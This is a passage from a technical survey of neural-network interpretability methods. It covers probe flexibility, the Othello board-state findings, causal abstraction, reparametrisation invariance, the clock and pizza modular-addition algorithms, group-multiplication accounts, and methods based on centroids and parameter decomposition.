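| Half | 0.972 | 0.898 |
| Unchanged | 0.982 | 0.851 |
| Double | 0.985 | 0.709 |

The nonlinear probe stayed at about 0.99 throughout. The linear score was lowest in the network with the highest accuracy.

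For example, suppose a network places depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a square, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) respectively. The best linear prediction of depth is 0.5 for the first two corners and 2.5 for the other two, which gives an R² of 0.80. But each corner is the furthest point in its own direction, so an output layer that calculates one linear score per depth can choose correctly every time. If the four points were evenly spaced in order along a line, the R² would be 1, but the network's answers would be no more accurate.

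Something similar may have happened in Xu's networks. The probed layer is the last one, and transformers normally turn their final activations into scores by rescaling them and multiplying by a matrix. If Xu's networks do this too, this almost linear step still picks the right depth about 98% of the time. In similar transformers, Jiang's linear probes identified the depth with perfect accuracy, but they classified it among the possible depths instead of predicting a number.

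Xu describes the new encoding as deeply nonlinear, partly because a quadratic probe scored only 0.59. But a quadratic probe normally includes every linear probe as a special case, so if it scores lower than a linear one, the likely reasons are overfitting or a poor fit.

Xu suggests lowering weight decay after grokking to make a network easier to interpret. This would work for linear probes, but the extra training also changes the weights considerably, so findings from the retrained network may not apply to the original.

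### The price of a stronger probe

Nonlinear probes can detect quantities that linear probes miss, but a sufficiently flexible probe can also compute a quantity that the network never computed. For example, a large enough probe could learn to count brackets from the raw sequence even if the network had computed nothing. The nonlinear score of 0.99 in the Dyck networks is credible mainly because the networks also output the correct depth. Researchers lack this evidence when the quantity is an intermediate step that never appears in the output.

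Researchers have proposed several ways to penalise a probe's flexibility. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), for example, measures how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, so it accounts for the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Researchers have not settled how flexible a probe should be.

The same problem affects causal abstraction, a method that uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. To test for an intermediate variable in the algorithm, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and converts the activations to new coordinates with a reversible map. They replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable in one run with those from the other, convert back, and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same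 swap. The researcher trains the map to make the outputs match as often as possible.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every possible output.

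In practice, the problem extended beyond the theorem. On indirect object identification, the name task described earlier, flexible maps matched Pythia language models almost perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close only after the model had been trained. The flexible maps passed tests on ordinary unseen sentences but failed when the sentences used new names, so harder generalisation tests can expose some false matches.

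Researchers therefore have to choose between linear maps, which may miss a variable, and flexible maps, which may find one that isn't there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in a nonlinear form, although small recurrent networks do. This makes linear methods a reasonable default, but most searches have used these methods, which would tend to overlook variables stored nonlinearly.

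### Board states in Othello

Probing's best-known success came from finding the right labels for a linear probe. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. The model learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with 88% to 98% accuracy, but linear probes reached only 76% to 79%. This gap left open the possibility that the nonlinear probes, rather than the network, had computed the state of the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this possibility.

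*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely answered the objection by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", meaning the player about to move and the opponent. Linear probes worked very well with these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 91% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last three.

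The labels matter because the players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next. Converting one set of labels into the other requires reversing the answer depending on whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. The nonlinear probe had apparently been doing this conversion, while the network had done the harder task of tracking the flips.

Some of the board can be predicted without accounting for flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline that uses only which player last played on each square and when. It concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest when the probes use the labels "mine" and "yours".

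The interventions provide the evidence that the network uses this board. To change a square from "mine" to "yours", researchers add the probe's direction for the new state to the activations:

h → h + γw

Here w is the probe's weight vector for "yours" on that square, and γ sets the size of the change. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the edited board. Li and colleagues had already found that the predictions followed the edited board when they used their nonlinear probe, and the simpler linear edit had the same effect. Researchers usually make the change at several layers, because more than one layer builds the board and uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that changing a single layer also had some effect.

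The probe was trained only to read the board, so its directions would be unlikely to also change the legal moves correctly, square by square, if the network didn't use them. Later work supports this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the network's computation as two steps, first updating the board and then working out the legal moves. Linear probes can also identify which discs flip on each move.

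*MetaOthello* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to test whether networks trained on more than one version of the game use their board representations in the same way. Similar probe directions alone would not show that they do.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

An intervention is weaker evidence when researchers choose its direction because it produces the desired effect. For example, in the two-layer network from the beginning of this section, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in x₂, which the network ignores. Copying the component of h along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the second run to the first moves h from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 1.5. This makes x₂ appear to control the output, but the output rises only because moving h along the diagonal also changes h₁.

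In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in language models. They used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia 1B preferred a singular or plural verb, even though English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender.

Their second case is more worrying because the variable, the carry in addition, is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and without it the answer would be 81. The researchers found an intervention in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to switch this carry on and off. It used one direction that distinguished sums with a carry from those without, and another that raised or lowered the answer by ten. Deleting both directions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model may still use a carry, since Jiang's results show that information can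 survive such a deletion, but the researchers had not found the mechanism it normally uses.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether copying an activation that probes can read would transfer a computation to another prompt. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, a set of attention heads was important for adding and subtracting times, and probes could read task information from those heads. Restoring the leading head's activation after ablation repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke copied that activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the score of the addition answer rose no more than it did when the activation came from another subtraction prompt.

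Quirke also found a direction that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside longer expressions such as (a + b) × c. Adding it to the activations never made the model give the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. This rules out a large effect from that edit, but the operation could still depend on other directions or layers.

### What a probe can establish about an algorithm

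On its own, a probe can show where a quantity becomes readable. In a network that adds modulo 97, for example, a linear probe might find the cosine and sine of the sum's angle after the MLP but not before it. If the probe scored much lower on an untrained network and on a suitable control task, this would suggest that the MLP had learned to compute the sum. A failure to find the quantity would be weaker evidence, because the network might store it in a form the probe can't read.

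Repeated deletion could then test whether later layers need the information the probe found, and editing that information could test how they use it. To change the sum from 14 to 19, one would rotate the network's position on each circle by five steps, an angle of 10πk/97 for frequency k. If the answer rose by 5 for almost every pair of inputs, that would be strong evidence that later layers read the sum from those circles. It would not show how the MLP had combined the two numbers, because the edit comes after that step.

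## What representations and input-output behaviour each leave open

Editing activations can show that later layers read a quantity from them, but many different later layers could read the same activations. Many different activations can also lead to the same outputs. A linear network with two layers of weights is enough to show both.

### One invertible matrix

The network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden state h, then multiplies h by W₂ to get the output y:

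h = W₁x

y = W₂h

Let W₁ be the identity matrix, so that h = x, and let W₂ = (1, 2), so that y = x₁ + 2x₂. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden state becomes Qh, but the output stays the same for every input because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

Suppose Q triples the first coordinate and halves the second. The output weights become (1/3, 4). The table compares the original network with this stretched one, and with a network that keeps the original W₁ but has the output weights (2, −1). Each cell gives the hidden state and then the output:

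| Input | Original network | Stretched network | New output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) → 1 | (3, 0) → 1 | (1, 0) → 2 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) → 2 | (0, 0.5) → 2 | (0, 1) → −1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) → 3 | (3, 0.5) → 3 | (1, 1) → 1 |

Stretching changes every distance between the hidden states. In the original network, the hidden state for (1, 1) is a distance of 1 from each of the others. In the stretched network, it is 0.5 from the one for (1, 0) and 3 from the one for (0, 1). Someone comparing hidden states would conclude that the network now treats (1, 1) as nearly the same as (1, 0), but its outputs haven't changed. Changing only the output weights changes every output while leaving every hidden state where it was.

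A linear probe can compensate for the stretching, since its weights can absorb Q⁻¹. But the stretching changes the training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which minimises squared error. An error in the first coordinate now counts 36 times as much, relative to the same error in the second, as it did before the stretching. An SAE with a limited dictionary might therefore divide its entries differently even though the network computes the same thing.

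### What narrows the choice of representation

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution that a two-layer linear network can have. They start from all the weights that reach the lowest possible error on the training data, and then pick out three narrower classes by what else the weights minimise. "Size" here means the sum of the squared entries:

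| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarities between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden states plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the data |

A network's hidden states can be almost unconstrained even when it solves its task perfectly. For example, in a task where the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, one perfect solution has hidden states that form the outline of an elephant. In the two minimum-norm classes of solutions, the training data determine all the similarities between hidden states, though the hidden states can still rotate or reflect as a whole.

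In the example above, the squared weights add up to 7 in the original network and about 25 in the stretched one. The smallest possible total is about 4.5. A network with that total places all its hidden states on a single line, at positions proportional to the answers 1, 2 and 3, and drops everything else about the inputs, so its representation does reflect its task.

Test error and robustness to input noise depend only on the product W₂W₁, which any Q leaves unchanged, so neither favours a minimum representation-norm solution. Robustness to noise in the weights can favour one. Errors in W₂ multiply the hidden states, so they do more damage when the hidden states are large. Errors in W₁ pass through W₂, so their effect grows with the size of W₂. If the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the expected extra error is lowest when the total size of the hidden states and W₂ is lowest, which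 is the definition of a minimum representation-norm solution.

In the example, small independent errors in all the weights add about 3.5 times as much squared error to the stretched network as to the original. They add roughly a third less to the network with the smallest weights than to the original.

Braun and colleagues couldn't list all the solutions of a nonlinear network, so they tested the idea by simulation. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image, although its scores could change.

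Other alterations left the whole input-output mapping unchanged, such as adding neurons whose output no later layer uses, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. As Braun and colleagues increased the noise in the weights, networks with rescaled, unused or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication reduced accuracy less than the other alterations because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

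These results concern which solutions exist and give little evidence about which ones training finds. But weight decay penalises large weights, so in a linear network it favours the minimum weight-norm class. Xu's networks had strong weight decay, which makes a representation like the elephant unlikely. Linear-probe scores still fell in the bracket-tracking networks, so weight decay doesn't make their representations easy to read.

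The activations of independently trained language models seem to differ by at least a rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than predicting their average would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the SAE did almost as well as on its own network. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

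A rotation preserves all distances, so it is a milder change than the stretching above. It still matters when following SAE features through training, because McCann found the same effect between checkpoints of a single run. If a dictionary stops working on a later checkpoint, the representation may only have rotated.

### When similar representations do guarantee similar function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proved that if two representations are similar, they must also be functionally similar. This sounds like the opposite of the previous result, but both are correct because the terms have different meanings in each.

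Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the answer, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Because the answer to a task is a function of the input, representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task.

By these definitions, the original and stretched networks have similar representations because Q is invertible. The network with new output weights also counts as functionally similar to the original for either task, even though its outputs differ, because an ideal reader could compute x₁ + 2x₂ or 2x₁ − x₂ from its hidden states. Braun and colleagues instead compare the networks' actual outputs.

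The guarantee holds in only one direction. The network with the smallest weights keeps only x₁ + 2x₂, so the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden state. This network keeps everything the task needs and is functionally similar to the original, but nobody could recover the input from its hidden state.

An ideal reader is unrealistic, so Almudévar and Ortega also define similarity for a limited family of predictors, such as linear ones. The usable information in h about y is then

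(lowest error without h) − (lowest error with h)

where both errors are cross-entropies and both minimums are over the chosen family. The original and stretched networks are equivalent if the family allows any linear map, but they can differ if it allows only rotations. So whether two representations are similar depends partly on how flexible the comparison is, much as a probe's accuracy depends on the type of probe.

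The guarantee covers what some later layer could compute from a network's hidden states. The actual later layers may compute something else, so the guarantee doesn't let anyone infer the network's behaviour from those states.

### Clock and pizza

Knowing a network's output for every input also doesn't tell us how it computes those outputs. In modular addition, researchers can test every possible input, and two networks that get them all right may still compute the answers differently.

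*The Clock and the Pizza* compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at equal weights on its inputs. Both placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use Nanda and colleagues' method, the "clock" algorithm, which multiplies sines and cosines.

The network with fixed attention averages the two points instead. On a twelve-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, a little inside the rim. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the halfway point is on the rim at 30 degrees, directly opposite. The halfway points of all pairs that add to 2 lie on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The area nearest each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza, and the network has to identify which pair of slices contains the halfway point. It can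 do this using absolute values, which a layer of ordinary neurons can easily compute.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For 10 + 4 the halfway point is the centre itself, which lies on every line. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With w = 2πk/p as before, the score of a candidate answer c on one circle is

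clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor lowers the pizza network's score for the right answer when a and b are far apart on the circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* used this to tell the networks apart, with a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right answer's score depends less on a − b. The measure was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When the analysis kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

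Another check compared the gradients with respect to the two inputs. If a network averages its inputs, a small change to either one has the same effect, whereas if it multiplies them, the effects generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

The dependence on a − b is visible in the output scores alone, so a detailed enough record of input-output behaviour helped here. This doesn't work in general, because the stretched network's outputs match the original's to the last digit. The two algorithms also don't cover every case. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among deeper ones the share was 6% to 12%.

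### One algorithm or two

Later papers dispute how different the clock and the pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* groups them under the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 13 of the numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, but only one of these, 10, also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a given remainder form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

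A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use in this way. But a neuron that follows one wave is active only for numbers on part of a circle. Those numbers also form a set of candidates, and a few waves of different frequencies leave only one candidate that is in every set. The paper calls these sets approximate cosets, and found that the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts. It compares the result to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, clock and pizza networks use the same general procedure but implement it differently.

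Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network also carry it out in the same way. They collected all the neurons that follow one frequency in the original paper's trained networks and looked at the inputs to those neurons for every pair of numbers a and b. In both kinds of network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the averaging in the pizza algorithm predicts. The network that supposedly ran the clock algorithm also had neurons that were most active when a and b were close.

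Their explanation starts from a typical first-layer neuron, whose input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the group of neurons depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which gives the disc. If φ and ψ are independent, the group represents the two positions separately, and the points form a torus (the surface of a ring). Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ matched closely in those with either type of attention. The torus appeared in networks without attention that received the two numbers side by side.

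This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start alike. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm doesn't occur naturally in practice, but their experiments don't support so broad a claim. All their networks worked modulo 59 with very weak weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that multiplied sines and cosines in a network that worked modulo 113. The measured difference between 0.17 and 0.85 also needs explaining, even if it turns out to be a difference of degree.

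### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute concerns a harder task, in which a network receives two permutations of five objects and has to output their product, the permutation that results from performing one after the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group known as S₅.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) concluded that networks solve this with irreducible representations. A representation in this sense is a rule that assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. An irreducible one has no smaller representation inside it. On this account, the network learns the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product. The waves of modular addition are the simplest case, because adding angles is the same as multiplying rotation matrices.

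In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same network design on the same task and found a different algorithm. In their account, neurons detect simple properties of the product, such as whether it moves object 5 to position 1. The permutation on the right acts first and moves object 5 to some position. The permutation on the left moves the object in some position to position 1. The product moves object 5 to position 1 only if these two positions are the same.

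One neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracts the right permutation's value from the left one's. If the right permutation moves 5 to position 3 and the left one moves position 3 to 1, the result is 0 − 0 = 0. If the left one moves position 4 to 1 instead, the result is −2 − 0 = −2. Zero therefore means the product moves 5 to 1. A neuron also outputs zero for negative inputs, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to tell the two cases apart. The permutations that move 5 to 1 form a coset, and 25 facts of this kind are enough to identify every element of S₅.

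Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions, but still warn that it is very hard to be confident in such conclusions, even for a task this simple. Part of the difficulty is that the two accounts overlap mathematically. A table of which object goes to which position is a permutation matrix, which splits into a constant part and a four-dimensional irreducible representation. A network that checks positions will therefore correlate strongly with that representation.

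Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this overlap to bring the accounts together. They found that the networks learn a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. For the four-dimensional representation of S₅, the set can be five evenly spaced vectors, and multiplying by an element's matrix permutes them as the element permutes the five objects. The same neurons can therefore be described in terms of either matrices or positions.

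Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test than correlation. A correct explanation should let them prove a minimum accuracy for the network with less work than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. Their explanation gave proofs three times faster than trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof method may be too coarse. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

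A 2026 experiment tried to distinguish between the two accounts directly. Much of the earlier evidence consisted of correlations with characters, which are the sums of the matrices' diagonal entries. The experiment used the dihedral and dicyclic groups of 104 elements, which have identical character tables but different subgroups. If networks rely on cosets, the two groups should produce different traces in them.

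The results gave the coset account no extra support. A linear probe could often identify an element's coset, but on average it did 4 to 5 percentage points worse than a prediction from the irreducible representations that the network already used. There was also no reliable difference between the groups in how much the output depended on the full matrices, beyond their characters.

This is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems. The probes covered only normal subgroups, for which the cosets of two elements determine the coset of their product. The S₅ networks that Stander and colleagues studied relied mostly on subgroups that aren't normal. A probe also can't distinguish two algorithms that hold the same information.

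The clearest difference appeared during training. The dihedral group's networks generalised in 35 of 38 runs, after about 20,000 passes through the data on average, while the dicyclic group's networks did so in 29 of 38, after about 40,000. Measurements on the finished networks did not show this difference. It doesn't favour either account, since the groups are different tasks and one may be harder.

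In all these cases, everyone agreed about what the networks output, so a description of the overall function can't settle the disagreements about the steps between input and output.

### Whether functional modes escape the objection

Xu's functional modes don't avoid this problem, although they record responses to weight changes and not just outputs. Xu measures those responses as squared movements of the residual stream, so they depend on how the network arranges its hidden states.

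The two-layer example shows this. If every entry of W₁ increases by 1% in both the original and the stretched network, all the outputs rise by 1% in both. The hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) move equally far in the original network, but in the stretched one the squared movement for (1, 0) is 36 times that for (0, 1). Xu's measure would therefore show a flat pattern in the original network and a steep one in the stretched network, although the function changes in the same way in both.

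Measuring the change in the logits would avoid this. The difference may be modest in Xu's networks, because Xu takes the residual stream after the last layer, just before the network computes the logits. But a single matrix that maps 128 numbers to 97 logits discards at least 31 dimensions, so some of the measured movement may never affect an answer.

Responses to weight changes contain information beyond the overall function. Adding 0.01 to both diagonal entries of W₁, without adjusting for the stretching, raises the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 0.01 and 0.02 in the original network, and by about 0.003 and 0.04 in the stretched one. This test distinguishes the two networks even though they compute the same function, so to that extent the objection does not apply to functional modes.

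Measured responses may not contain enough information to identify an algorithm. For addition, Xu averages the response over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum. This removes any dependence on a − b, which distinguishes the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. Xu's finer analysis found the power concentrated at equal frequencies of a and b, but this wouldn't rule out the pizza algorithm, because a response that followed the pizza formula would still have about 81% of its power at equal frequencies.

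Xu conjectures that training favours weight changes whose effects follow the task's natural waves. Clock networks, pizza networks and networks with approximate cosets all use those waves, so a clean wave in the response is consistent with all three. A better test would train networks with fixed attention and with ordinary attention, keep the full table of responses, and sort it by a − b as well as by a + b. If the tables differed consistently between the two kinds of network, functional modes would reveal something about the algorithm. If the tables were similar, either the modes identify only the frequencies, or Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the networks differ little.

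## Methods that describe a network by what its parts compute

Several groups have tried to describe the steps between input and output directly, without first interpreting the hidden states. Layers and heads may be poor units for this. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that a computation that takes several layers can often be rewritten as one layer, and that known circuits run across layers. They conclude that the basic units of computation are functional, and they ask that an explanation match the network's steps as well as its outputs.

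Three recent methods look for such units in different places. Centroids summarise how a component responds to small changes in its input, parameter decomposition divides the weights into parts, and ExPLAIND traces a network's output back to the training steps that produced it.

### Centroids

A component's Jacobian at a given input is a table of sensitivities. It has a row for each output and a column for each input, and every entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, reduce this table to one vector, the centroid, by adding up its rows:

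μ(x) = J(x)ᵀ1

Here 1 is a list of ones. The result is the gradient of the sum of the component's outputs, so one backward pass computes it without computing the full table.

Take a network with two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂

y₂ = 2h₁

For the input (2, 1), both neurons are active, so y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The rows of the Jacobian are (2, 0) and (2, 2), and the centroid is (4, 2). The network has four such cases:

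| Active neurons | Example input | Rows of the Jacobian | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | (2, 0) and (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Only h₁ | (1, 2) | (1, 1) and (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Only h₂ | (−1, −2) | (1, −1) and (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Neither | (−2, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The input (20, 10) has the same centroid as (2, 1), although its activations are ten times larger. In a ReLU network, the centroid depends only on which linear rule the network applies to the input. In a smooth network such as a transformer, the rule changes gradually, so this is only approximately true.

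Walker and colleagues hypothesize that a network's features are directions among its centroids. The small network shows why this is plausible. Crossing the line x₁ = x₂ switches h₂ on and moves the centroid from (3, 3) to (4, 2), a step of (1, −1) at right angles to the line. A network that needs a sharp boundary tends to have many nearly parallel switches along it, and crossing each one moves the centroid further in the same direction. When Walker and colleagues trained a network to classify points as inside or outside a star, the centroids of points along the star's edges gradually formed straight lines.

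This approach keeps the standard tools and changes only what goes into them. An SAE or a probe receives centroids instead of activations.

### How centroids performed

The clearest test used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. Walker and colleagues gave each picture one of ten colours and varied how closely colour correlated with class, training five networks at each of six levels of correlation. For each network, they trained one linear probe to read the colour from the activations entering the final two-layer classifier, and another to read it from that classifier's centroids. The probe on the activations could read the colour even when it was random and therefore useless for the task, while the probe on the centroids could read it only to the extent that it helped to predict the class.

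Walker and colleagues take this as evidence that centroids filter out information the network doesn't use. However, when colour and class match perfectly, knowing the class is enough to know the colour, so the centroids may contain only the class. Predicting the colour from the network's answer alone would test this. If that produced the same curve as the centroid probe, the experiment would show little about colour as a feature.

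In a second test, they trained SAEs on the last MLP block of DINOv2, an image transformer, allowing 8, 16, 32 or 64 active entries. A probe given only the SAE's active entries classified new images more accurately when the SAE was trained on centroids, on ten easily distinguished classes and on ten breeds of dog. The centroid SAE also used more of its dictionary on new images.

The centroid dictionary's entries closely resembled those of an SAE trained on the centroids of a newer model, DINOv3. When the SAEs were trained on activations instead, many entries had a best cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Walker and colleagues regard these low values as a sign of spurious features, but the values could also mean that the two models use different coordinates, as McCann found for separately trained language models. Centroids depend on those coordinates too, so the high similarity of the centroid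 dictionaries is the result that needs explaining.

On GPT2-Large, Walker and colleagues looked for a neuron that earlier researchers had found by patching. The neuron is in the 31st layer and helps the model predict "an", for instance after a sentence about picking fruit from an apple tree. They altered each neuron in that layer and measured how far the centroid moved as a share of the centroid's length, averaged over 256 points near the original input. The "an" neuron ranked in the top 0.2%, or roughly the top ten of 5,120. This method is useful for narrowing a search, but finding one known neuron falls well short of recovering a circuit.

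They also tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text transferred better to true and false statements when it used centroids instead of activations. Extracting the centroids took 2,329 seconds, compared with 470 for activations. The difference was only about 11% on DINO, but the paper's description of the extra time as negligible doesn't hold for Llama.

### What the sum of the rows leaves out

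Adding up the rows can erase the mapping completely. The map from x to (x, −x) has the rows 1 and −1, so its centroid is zero everywhere, the same as for a map that ignores its input. The map from x to (|x|, −|x|) changes its rule at zero, but its centroid stays the same. A change in rule can't be hidden this way in a single layer that ends with its ReLU neurons, because their outputs only bend upwards, so the bends can't cancel. They can cancel if another weight matrix follows.

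Modular addition is an example of this. In Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, each circle gives the answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). These scores add up to zero over all possible answers, whatever a and b are. A network that followed the algorithm perfectly would therefore have a centroid of zero for every question, and a real network's centroids would mainly reflect its departures from the algorithm. The same problem affects Xu's measurements of coupling between gradients and centroids, if Xu summed over all 97 logits.

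The sum is a poor choice for classifiers in general. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the usual training objective has no reason to shape the sum of the logits. In a classifier with one hidden layer, the centroid is

μ = Σ s_i w_i, over the active neurons

where w_i holds neuron i's input weights and s_i is the sum of its output weights. Plain gradient descent would leave s_i at its random starting value, because its updates to a neuron's output weights always add up to zero. (Walker and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each weight separately, so the cancellation in their networks was only approximate.) Their probes could still succeed because the set of active neurons depends on the class. In effect, the centroid is a summary of which neurons are active, with weightings that learning hardly controls.

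Walker and colleagues' ranking would have a similar problem in GPT-2. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream before each layer uses it, so the sum of an MLP's outputs has no effect. A neuron whose output weights add up to zero would get a score of zero in the ranking, however much it affected the answer. Using the gradient of the difference between two logits would avoid this, but the researcher would have to choose which outputs to compare.

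### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. The singular value decomposition that Ahmad and colleagues applied to attention heads does this too, but in parameter decomposition the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Many sets of parts therefore add up to the same matrix, and the method selects for sets that need few parts for each input in the data. For example, suppose a layer computes (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), and only one of the two inputs is nonzero at a time in the data. The matrix can be split into a part that reads x₁ and writes (1, 1) and a part that reads x₂ and writes (1, −1), or into one part for each output. For the input (3, 0), the first split needs only the part that reads x₁, while the second needs both of its parts, so the method selects the first.

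Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the current version, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire. It works as follows:

1. Write every weight matrix as a sum of parts plus a small remainder. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in a text.
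3. Multiply each part by a number between its g and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and a part with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount or vanish.
4. Adjust the parts and importances so that the model's predictions hardly change, while keeping the total importance low.

Removing any combination of unimportant parts must leave the predictions intact. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unimportant. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5. The requirement also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for each training example, because parts meant for other examples would distort the output if they were left in.

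The first version, from early 2025, used gradient-based attributions to decide which parts mattered. Each part was as large as the entire network, which limited the method to very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the attributions with random partial removals. It handled somewhat larger models and stopped the learned parts from shrinking. It also recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately, including some that shared neurons or spanned several layers. Related work recovered an induction head from a small transformer. The 2026 version adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging permitted removals.

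Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, decomposing everything except the matrices that convert words to vectors and back. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts, and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The number in use stayed almost the same when the method was given between half and four times as many parts. Transcoder dictionaries, by contrast, grew roughly in line with the space available, splitting broad features into narrower ones.

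Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary did much more damage. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore matter a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

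### Parts that cross attention heads

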